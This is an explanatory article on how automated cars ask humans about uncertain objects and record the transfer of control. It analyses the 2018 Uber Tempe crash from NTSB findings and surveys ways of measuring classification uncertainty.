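# Asking a human about uncertain objects in automated driving, and recording the transfer of control

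## Who drives an automated car, and when a human is asked to step in

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a car while switched on, including steering, braking, monitoring the road and deciding what to do next. Its cameras, radar and laser scanners sometimes detect an object whose class, position or motion the software cannot determine with enough confidence. The object may be a plastic bag or a child. Braking hard for every uncertain object would cause many unnecessary stops, but ignoring them would eventually lead the car to hit someone. Some designers therefore have the system ask a human about the object.

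When the system's uncertainty about an object passes a set limit, it sends a human a request. This can be a takeover request, for a human in the vehicle to resume driving, or an identification request, for a human only to say what the object is while the system keeps driving. The human acknowledges the request by an explicit act, such as pressing a button, answering aloud or turning the steering wheel. The system stores the exchange, with times, in a control log so that an investigator can later establish who was driving and what the system requested. If nobody answers, the car must be able to reach a safe state on its own, usually by slowing to a stop, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre.

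### Who watches the road at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The maker's division of work between the car and a human determines whether there is anyone to ask. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association whose scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere a human could drive). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the "dynamic driving task" as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, which excludes choices such as the destination. The task includes detecting and classifying objects as well as steering. The "fallback" is the separate job of resuming the driving, or bringing the car to a stable stop, after the automation fails or the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for.

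| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver |
| 3 | The ADS | A human, normally in the driver's seat, who responds to a request |
| 4 | The ADS | The ADS |

At Level 2, the car steers and holds its speed under the driver's constant supervision, so the driver must still notice a person in the road. At Level 3, the system monitors the road. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the driver to take over. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over without help, for instance where there is a clear shoulder, but they cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere, so they remain below Level 4. A Level 4 system must stop safely without human help. Its maker may still let a human take over, or may deliberately block this to reduce the risk of a crash.

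The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September with plainer labels. Level 3 is now automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", and Level 4 is automated driving "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Both editions base the level on the role the design assigns, regardless of what people do, so a Level 2 driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The level also applies to the function in use, so one car may run at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at Level 2 an hour later.

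An uncertain object does not fit neatly into this scheme, because nothing has failed and the car is still within its permitted conditions. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping, lists some unforeseen events that call for a takeover request: roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The list is open-ended but does not include doubt about what an object is, and the regulation confines these systems to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf include ambiguous observations of the surroundings among the reasons for a takeover. Asking a human about an uncertain object is thus a recognised use of the takeover request, though these basic definitions do not state this explicitly.

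### What is on public roads in late 2026

Level 2 dominates the market and is still spreading. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reports that in November 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced German approval for a system that assists the driver over a whole journey, with early access in Stuttgart and Munich before the end of the year. In January 2026 Mercedes had withdrawn its Level 3 function for motorway traffic jams in favour of a coming Level 2 system.

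China's industry ministry, by contrast, approved two Level 3 saloons on 15 December 2025, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. One, from BAIC, may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated highways and expressways in Beijing. The other, from Changan, may do so at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* quotes a Changan executive as saying that only the pilot operators may run the cars and that private customers cannot buy them, so some press accounts overstate the approval by describing it as "for sale". Volkswagen has a Level 3 permit for Hefei, but it covers only testing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*, which relays a report from the trade site Electrek.

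Level 4 cars operate mainly as driverless taxis in certain cities. The American company Waymo runs them in cities including Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin. In late 2026, a private motorist is unlikely ever to have received a takeover request from a Level 3 car, and many of the people who supervise or advise automated cars are paid to do so.

### The three people who may receive a request

A safety operator is an employee who sits in a test vehicle to supervise the ADS and intervene. The AVSC, an industry consortium, calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers prototypes from Level 3 to Level 5, so a safety operator may sit in a car whose finished version will need no human. During a test, a human may have to watch the road even though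 the level's definition assigns that work to the ADS.

Bloomfield and colleagues explain why supervising an automated car gets harder as the car improves. Humans are poor at continuous monitoring. When operators seldom need to intervene, they lose track of the traffic and have reason to dismiss a sign of danger as a false alarm. During testing, operators also report the hazards they can easily spot and engineers fix those, so the remaining hazards tend to be ones that operators find difficult to notice or handle.

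A fallback-ready user is a person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car who need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, adds that this person must be qualified and able to drive, and must react to an evident failure of the vehicle. On taking over, the user becomes the driver. In an example from FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), a car in a motorway jam comes upon emergency crews directing traffic to an exit after a serious crash. The ADS issues a takeover request, and the user drives from there. People's Daily reports that in the Chinese pilot cars, the person at the wheel may look away for a while but may not leave the seat, unfasten the belt or keep their eyes closed for long.

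A remote assistant gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle from elsewhere, often an operations centre, without driving it. AVSC (2023) describes this help as guidance, suggestions or recommendations, which a vehicle can request when it meets circumstances its designers did not provide for. The assistant may suggest a path, give the vehicle a new goal or name an object. BSI (2023), the British standards body, expressly excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from the role. The assistant's answer may take a while, and the car has to stay safe until it arrives.

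SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance with the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. In remote driving, a person in the operations centre steers the car past using a joystick and a video link, while in remote assistance that person sends instructions and the car carries out the pass. According to the interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a car that depends on the joystick counts as Level 3, and a car that needs only the instructions counts as Level 4.

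### From detection to braking: a person pushing a bicycle

Any of these people may have to make up for a weakness in the software, so it helps to know where the weakness arises. Engineers commonly divide the software's work into five steps. Suppose a person is pushing a bicycle across the road in front of an automated car.

1. Detection. The sensors return a cluster of points or pixels that stands out from the road surface, and the software registers that something is there.
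2. Classification. The software attaches a label from a fixed list, such as car, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown, usually with a score. A person pushing a bicycle has legs as well as wheels and partly matches two labels.
3. Tracking. The software links detections from successive moments into one history and computes speed and direction from it.
4. Path prediction. The software projects where the object will be over the next few seconds.
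5. Motion planning. The software selects a path and speed for the car that stay clear of the predicted paths.

In many designs, the software uses an object's label to predict how it will move. It may predict that a cyclist will ride along the lane and a pedestrian will cross it, and may treat an unknown object as stationary. Prediction is difficult even when the label is right. Bloomfield and colleagues single out predicting what other road users intend, such as by reading a pedestrian's body language, as a particular challenge.

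The label that the software gives a detected object can determine whether the car brakes for it. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. A person 60 m ahead is 5 m to the left of the 2 m wide strip of road in the car's path, and is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. When the car arrives 4.3 seconds later, the person will have walked 6 m and will be in the middle of the strip. If the label is "pedestrian", the software can predict the collision immediately, and gentle braking of a little over 1.6 m/s² stops the car in time. If the label is "bicycle", the software may predict a path parallel to the car's. If it is "unknown", the software may predict that the person will stay 5 m to the side. With either of these predictions, the software expects no collision and the car keeps its speed, even though the sensors detected the person.

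A label that keeps changing can be as harmful as a wrong one. In some designs, each new label starts a new track and discards the old history, so the object's speed is unknown until the system has recorded enough new positions. If this goes on for 3 seconds, the car has covered almost 42 m and has 18 m left. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 5.3 m/s², even if the brakes act instantly. The person has not yet stepped into the car's path. The United Nations regulation uses the term "imminent collision risk" for a situation in which braking below 5 m/s² can no longer avoid a collision. The car in the example has just passed that threshold, with 1.3 seconds left at its current speed.

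The two kinds of request enter this chain at different points. A human who accepts a takeover request does the work of all five steps. A human who answers an identification request supplies the label alone, and the software continues to track, predict and plan with that answer. A wrong answer from the human spoils the later steps in the same way as a wrong label from the software. (Some newer systems train a single neural network to do several of the steps together. In those, a separate label may not exist for anyone to correct.)

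### What "transfer of control" can mean

"Transfer of control" can refer to transferring the driving, a single judgement about an object, or the legal duty of care, which is the obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. A request may transfer one of these without the others.

SAE International's *Automated driving* calls the takeover request a "request to intervene" and defines it as a notification that a human should promptly begin or resume driving. The United Nations regulation uses the term "transition demand" for a procedure that transfers the driving from the system to a human. Neither definition treats the transfer as complete once the message is sent. The system keeps driving in the meantime, and under the UN rule it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to resume control. The word "handover" is best kept for the whole process, from the request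 to stable manual driving.

A human can make a judgement for an automated car without taking over the driving. This is normal in remote assistance, and it happened in Austin in 2026, when a remote human gave the wrong answer to a Waymo car's query about a school bus.

Separate rules govern the duty of care, and they differ between countries. City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* describes Chinese regulations of June 2025 under which the carmaker bears the main responsibility while a Level 3 system is active, and the driver is liable only after failing to respond to a takeover request. Under that rule, a driver who ignores a request could become liable while the system is still driving. City News Service calls the rule a framework with details to come, and asks how a driver could prove that the system had failed when the carmaker holds the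 logs. In China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), Liu Fawang, a Chinese official, gives a looser account in which responsibility for the driving task at Level 3 can be divided among the driver, the manufacturer and the system's supplier.

A safety operator has a different role, which is to supervise from the start of the trip, whether or not the car issues a request to step in. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, the operator received no request about the object ahead.

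## The 2018 Tempe crash: an uncertain object and no request to the operator

On 18 March 2018, just before 10 p.m., a Volvo XC90 test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, which had been driving for about 19 minutes with one safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber and reconstructed the last seconds before the impact. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main account of the crash.

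The system was a prototype that could drive only on routes Uber had mapped in advance. According to the NTSB, Uber intended it to be Level 4, so the finished car would not have needed a human to take over. Uber was still testing the software in March 2018, so it is a poor guide to how driverless taxis work today. The crash is useful here because investigators could see, to a tenth of a second, how the software labeled an object, what it predicted from that label and when it first alerted the operator.

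### From first detection to impact

The car was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 72 km/h (45 mph, the speed limit). Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a place with no crosswalk. The software combined data from a lidar (a laser scanner) on the roof, eight radars and a set of cameras. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
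|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path | First detection, at about 107 m; radar estimates a speed |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (lidar) | Static | The software treats this as a new object of unknown speed |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Static | New label, no history |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The label holds, so there is some history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | Each change removes the history |
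| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Static | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | The label holds |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The steering plan no longer works; the software recognises an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | First sound to the operator; the software plans a gradual slowdown |
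| 0.02 | 63 | – | – | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had been slowing slightly since 1.5 seconds before the impact because its route included a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to Herzberg.

The system reported no sensor failure during the trip. It tracked an object for more than five seconds but never labelled it a pedestrian.

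### Why the software predicted no collision

The software predicted an object's path from the usual goal of that class of object and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. For example, a vehicle in a lane had the goal of continuing along the lane. Two design choices made this method fail for an object that was hard to classify.

First, as in the earlier invented example, the software stopped using an object's history whenever its label changed, so it treated the woman crossing the road as a series of new objects. At 5.6 seconds, radar had estimated a speed, but the software counted the lidar detection 0.4 seconds later as a new object and could not determine its velocity.

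The other choice was to give objects labeled "other" no goal and treat their current position as fixed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, adds that the software treated an "other" object as a possible obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path. The software was therefore less likely to slow the car for an object it could not classify.

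Steadier labels might not have helped, because none of the labels the software used produced a path across the road. When "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assigned the object the goal of travelling along the left lane, parallel to the car. The effect of the "static" assumption is clearest at 1.5 seconds, when the plan was to pass to the right of the object, the direction in which Herzberg was walking. Within 0.3 seconds she had moved far enough to make that impossible, and the software detected the danger only because she was now in front of the car.

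Even the label "pedestrian" might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could, however, predict a crossing from their observed speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB is less clear about why the software never applied that label. It attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk at that spot, but elsewhere says the system could identify pedestrians and merely did not expect them to jaywalk.

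Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between junctions, and its training course used motorised dummies to rehearse this.

### Action suppression: one second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the "jerk" limit). When the software recognised an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, either the software would check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator would take control.

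If the danger remained after the second had passed and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

The first outcome was unlikely if the obstacle was real and stayed in the way. The situation counted as an emergency because it already required more braking than Uber allowed, and a second later the car would be about 20 metres closer. The design worked well for false alarms, which tend to disappear, but with a real person ahead it usually led to a late sound and gentle braking.

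Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 8.4 m/s², which is above Uber's limit of 7 m/s². Tempe police found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, so a full stop was physically possible, but with less than two metres to spare and only if the brakes acted at once. Uber also limited jerk to 5 m/s³, at which braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Removing the one-second wait alone would therefore have reduced the speed of the impact without preventing it, and the software had to recognise the danger earlier to avoid the crash.

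Uber told the NTSB that it adopted action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the software would make a violent manoeuvre to avoid a hazard that did not exist. The concern was reasonable, since needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) also relays a report by Amir Efrati of The Information, who cited two anonymous sources at Uber as saying that the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. The NTSB accepts that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objects to combining the pause with a design that would not brake just to lessen an impact, because this left the operator as almost the only protection.

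The NTSB states that the operator received no alert when action suppression began holding back the brakes. Its timeline puts the first sound one second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. Press accounts disagree about when the warning came, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* wrongly says that the system held back the brakes "while simultaneously alerting" the safety driver.

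Other accounts err in the opposite direction because they rely on the NTSB's preliminary findings of May 2018. Streetsblog quotes from these the sentence "The system is not designed to alert the operator", and MIT Technology Review's *Uber's autonomous vehicle saw pedestrian six seconds before fatal accident* likewise reports that Uber had created no way to tell the operator to brake. The final report corrects this: an alert existed, but the software reserved it for collisions that it had already concluded it could not prevent. (The final report also moves the recognition of the emergency from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact.)

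Uber's engineers included the one-second delay partly so that a human could judge whether the hazard was real, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

### The operator's instructions and the alerts she could expect

While the system was driving, Uber required its operators to watch the road and the system's behaviour, take control in an emergency, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. Their duties did not include answering questions from the car about what it had detected.

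The NTSB adds in a footnote that Uber wanted the operator to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system made an error or misclassified an object. The likely purpose was to stop operators from taking over each time the software made a harmless error. The policy required operators to tell dangerous errors from harmless ones by watching the road, without knowing the software's output. Uber's distinction between a misclassification and an imminent collision did not hold in Tempe, where the misclassification allowed the collision to become imminent.

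While the car was moving, the tablet displayed the car's route and progress. With one or two touches, the operator could also "tag" an outside event such as a stopped school bus, an odd action by the system or an equipment fault, as a note for Uber's engineers. After she re-engaged the system 19 minutes before the crash, the tablet showed nothing that needed her input, even during the five seconds in which the system kept changing its label for the object.

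Uber did build alerts for other situations. When the car was about to leave the mapped area, it sounded an early warning for the operator to take control. If she did not respond, it sounded another as the system disengaged and began to slow the car. If a sensor failed or the system had a fault, such as a problem with data recording, the system disengaged suddenly and alerted the operator at the same moment. Earlier on the trip that ended in the crash, the operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging.

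The car therefore had a working takeover request, and Uber had decided which events would trigger it. These included a problem with the data recorder, but not an object whose classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" in 1.1 seconds. The switching was a sign that the software's classification was uncertain, but the NTSB describes no step at which it could lead to a request.

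Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one ready to take over and the other in the passenger seat, recording events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. The NTSB considers the removal of the second person the loss of a safeguard, because that person could also watch the road and their presence reminded the first person of her job.

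### Where the operator was looking

A camera inside the car recorded the operator's face. The car was on public roads for almost 39 minutes before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. The NTSB found that the operator spent 34 per cent of that moving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during her first lap of the route.

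In about the last three minutes before impact, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The final one began about 6 seconds before impact, slightly before the first radar detection, and lasted about 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet's data show no interaction at that time. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

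The operator looked up about one second before impact, some 0.8 seconds before the alert sounded, so the alert cannot have made her look. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Her distraction and the lack of a request to her were separate failures. The system would not have asked an attentive operator about the object either, though that operator could have seen it for herself.

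### The Volvo warning and braking that Uber switched off

Volvo built the XC90 with a system that warned the driver of a collision ahead and braked if the driver did not react. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The system worked when a human drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's software took over.

Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) gives the correct time for the alarm but says that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to prevent stop-and-go driving. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for disabling it. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The concern about needless braking instead explains action suppression, a feature of Uber's own software.

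The NTSB had a simulation in which Volvo tested how its system would have responded. Volvo varied Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle across 20 versions of the event. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and applied the brakes at 1.4 seconds. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h (10 mph).

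Volvo produced these results for its own product, and they assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Its pedestrian detection was also meant for speeds of up to 69 km/h, about the speed of the car at that moment. Tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provide some independent support. Thatcham drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe car towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

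The warning is as relevant here as the braking. In the simulation it sounds at 2.5 seconds, when Uber's software was predicting that a bicycle would continue harmlessly along the next lane. Volvo's system did not need to classify the object before alerting the driver. By switching that system off, Uber removed the only device in the car that could have alerted the operator to Herzberg in time to act.

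### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h (25 mph). The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, so braking reaches 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. After Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on while Uber's system drove.

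Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path across the road and began braking more than 4 seconds before that impact. Uber was testing its own repair on a case its engineers already knew. It also said that removing action suppression had not increased false hard braking. However, its cars were by then driving at little more than half their former top speed, so this result does not show how often the same software would have braked needlessly at 72 km/h.

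After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. Supervisors had rarely checked the older camera's recordings before the crash. Volvo's collision warning could now also alert the operator to an imminent crash. The changes the NTSB lists do not include a request to the operator when the software cannot determine what an object is.

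## How a car measures its doubt about an object and decides whether to ask

A system can send a request about an uncertain object only if its software expresses the uncertainty as a number and compares it with a limit. Researchers have developed several measures that could trigger a request, but most work only if the detector has found the object. Even with a good measure, a request is worthwhile only if the human is likely to do better than the software and needless requests are rare enough that people keep responding.

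### Existence, class, position and motion

The software can be uncertain about whether an object exists, what it is, where it is and where it will go.

| Uncertainty about | Usual measure | What a human can add |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A detection score for each proposed object | Whether anything is there |
| Class | A probability for each label | The name of the object |
| Position | A spread around each edge of the predicted box | Little, since a laser scanner measures distance better than the eye |
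| Motion | Probabilities for several possible paths | A judgement of what a person intends to do |

*Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction* (Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2023) assigns judgements about intention to the human, because people can draw on driving experience and their understanding of how others behave. It leaves short-range detection to the machine, because the machine is more reliable at it and there is no time to wait for a human's answer.

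Existence is a matter of degree because a detector proposes many boxes in each image, and the software discards those with low scores. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive the cut-off from the cost of each error. Suppose that avoiding one missed object is worth λ false detections. Keeping a box that is real with probability p costs 1 − p false detections on average, and dropping it costs λp. Keeping it is therefore the cheaper choice when

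p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If missing a real object is ten times as bad as reporting a false one, the software should keep any box with at least a 9.1 per cent chance of being real. A cautious detector therefore reports many objects that probably do not exist.

### Class probabilities and entropy

For each object it keeps, the detector gives every label on its list a probability. The simplest measure of doubt is the highest of these: the lower it is, the less certain the label. Entropy uses all of them:

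H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of label k, and the entropy is in bits. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. Uber's software had four labels, so the maximum is 2 bits. If an object is given a probability of 97 per cent for "vehicle" and 1 per cent for each of the other labels, the entropy is 0.24 bits. If it is given 45 per cent for "bicycle", 40 for "pedestrian", 10 for "vehicle" and 5 for "other", the entropy is 1.6 bits.

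Entropy does not depend on which labels are competing, so a tie between "car" and "truck" scores as high as a tie between "bicycle" and "pedestrian", although only the second is likely to change the predicted path. Taylor and colleagues merge labels into vehicles, two-wheelers and people when they count errors, because confusing a car with a truck does not make the detector miss a hazard. A car could merge labels in the same way before computing the entropy it uses to decide whether to ask.

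### Calibration: whether 90 per cent means 90 per cent

A limit such as "ask when the best label has less than 90 per cent" is useful only if the probabilities match how often the detector is right. When they do, the detector is calibrated. A common measure of the mismatch sorts detections into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct detections:

calibration error = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |sᵢ − aᵢ|

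Bin i contains nᵢ of the n detections, with average score sᵢ and fraction correct aᵢ. Suppose a detector makes 100 detections with scores around 0.9, of which 75 are correct, and 100 with scores around 0.6, of which 55 are correct. The error is half of 0.15 plus half of 0.05, or 10 per cent. This detector is overconfident, and a limit of 90 per cent would accept objects that it gets wrong a quarter of the time.

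*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured this error for a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, a set of urban driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. It repeated the test on versions of the data corrupted with ten kinds of disturbance, at three strengths each.

| Calibration error | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
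|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Recalibrated for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Recalibrated, with a measure of unfamiliarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Recalibration fits a curve that converts the detector's scores into observed frequencies, without changing the detector itself. Here the curve was fitted to 40 per cent of the validation recordings. It cut the error sharply on normal data. On corrupted data the error grew again, to nearly four times its normal level for the lidar, because the curve was based on undisturbed recordings. Adding a measure of each object's unfamiliarity helped only slightly.

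The stated probability can also be too low. Taylor and colleagues found that, in fog, boxes with a stated 9.1 per cent chance of being real were real 17 per cent of the time. A fixed probability threshold for asking a human therefore corresponds to a different actual probability in each kind of weather, and nobody can know in advance whether a change in conditions will produce too many requests or too few.

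### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

Two objects can have the same entropy for different reasons. One may be a pedestrian so far away in the dark that no detector could tell her from a cyclist. The other may be in plain view but unlike anything in the training data. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (it comes from noise in the data) and the second epistemic (it comes from the model's lack of knowledge). More training data can reduce only the epistemic kind.

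An ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, can help to tell them apart. If the networks agree that an object is ambiguous, the data are probably noisy. If each is sure of a different label, the training data did not settle the matter. The usual formula subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of their averaged probabilities:

lack of knowledge = H(average of the probabilities) − average of H(each network)

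Suppose two networks both give "pedestrian" and "bicycle" 50 per cent each. The average of their predictions has 1 bit of entropy, and so does each network's own prediction, so the difference is zero. Now suppose one network gives "pedestrian" 90 per cent and "bicycle" 10 per cent, and the other gives the reverse. The average is still 50–50, with 1 bit of entropy, but each network's own prediction has only 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits come from their disagreement. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computing, runs a single network several times with different parts randomly switched off and compares the results.

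Both methods did poorly in the tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues. An ensemble of six had a calibration error of 9.1 per cent with the camera and 16.0 per cent with the lidar, slightly worse than one untreated detector, and it also detected objects less accurately. Six dropout runs had even worse calibration than the ensemble. The researchers attribute the poor results to a step that image classifiers do not need. Before averaging, the software has to decide which boxes from the different networks belong to the same object, and in crowded scenes it merged neighbouring cones and barriers. The result is stronger evidence against this way of combining boxes than against using disagreement as a warning sign.

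Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, prefer to measure noise. They argue that it indicates how difficult an individual object is, since noise estimates rise with distance, occlusion and poor image quality, while lack of knowledge shrinks as the model improves. This reasoning suits the task of drawing a wide enough box around a car. When deciding whether to ask a human, lack of knowledge matters at least as much, because a person may immediately recognise an object that was missing from the training data. A person is less certain to help when the problem is noise. Someone in the car sees the scene directly, but a remote assistant sees it through the car's cameras and may face the same dark, blurred shape.

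### Conformal prediction: a short list of possible labels

Conformal prediction replaces the detector's single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 99 per cent. It works with any detector and needs only a calibration set of objects whose true labels are known.

1. For each calibration object, rank the labels from most to least probable and add up the probabilities until the true label is included. This total is the object's score.
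2. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new object, add labels in order of probability until their total reaches the threshold. Those labels form the set.

With a threshold of 0.80, the object that scored 45 per cent for "bicycle" and 40 per cent for "pedestrian" gets the set {bicycle, pedestrian}. When a set contains labels that require different driving, the system asks a human to identify the object and offers those labels as the possible answers.

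Ries and colleagues tested such sets on KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, with 1,589 detections and 100 random divisions into calibration and test data. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the basic method produced sets averaging 3.46 labels. A variant that penalises long sets reduced the average to 1.77, and the sets contained the true label 99.85 per cent of the time. The detector's single best label was already right in more than 99 per cent of cases, so a system that asked whenever the set held two labels could send many requests about objects it had labelled correctly. The researchers did not try the method on their two harder datasets, where they expected larger sets.

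The same technique applies to position. When Ries and colleagues allowed each of the four box coordinates a 10 per cent error rate, the method guaranteed that at least 60 per cent of the enlarged boxes would contain the true one. On KITTI, about 75 per cent did. Widening the box in proportion to the estimated noise gave a closer fit, and 72 per cent of those boxes contained the true one.

The guarantee holds only if new objects resemble the calibration objects, an assumption that fails when the weather or the city changes. It is also an average over all objects, so a system can meet a 99 per cent rate overall and still make frequent errors on a rare class such as wheelchair users.

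### Objects outside the list, and labels that change

Class probabilities usually add up to 100 per cent across the listed labels, even when the object belongs to none of them. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* gives the example of Volvo's 2017 tests in Australia. Volvo had trained its system to recognise large animals such as deer and elk and predict their paths, but the system failed with kangaroos because of the way they move. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that a detector either gives an unknown object a known label with a score above the threshold or ignores it. The score does not show in either case that the object is unknown.

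Existing studies therefore usually add a separate module that sorts objects into familiar and unfamiliar, according to *Detecting What Matters* (2025). One way to build it is to record the detector's internal description of each object it found correctly during training and model which descriptions are common. A new object with a rare description counts as unfamiliar. Beemelmanns and colleagues added this measure to their recalibration. It also responded when they altered the brightness of the images, so it can flag an ordinary car in strange light as well as an unfamiliar object such as a kangaroo.

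Tests of such modules use street scenes with animals, unusual vehicles and debris. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) trains its method on street pictures with objects pasted in from everyday photographs. It reports how many ordinary pixels the method wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95 per cent of the pixels that belong to unfamiliar objects. This count does not convert directly into requests per hour, because one flagged object may cover ten pixels or ten thousand.

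The software can detect doubt without an extra network by counting how often an object's label changes within a short period and treating a high count as doubt. In Tempe, a rule of three changes within two seconds would have triggered about 3.8 seconds before impact, when Elaine Herzberg was about 76 metres away. However, that rule is easy to choose in hindsight, and it is unknown how often it would have triggered for harmless objects on Uber's other trips. A distant van's label can switch between "car" and "truck" for seconds without any danger, so a practical rule would count only changes that alter the object's predicted path.

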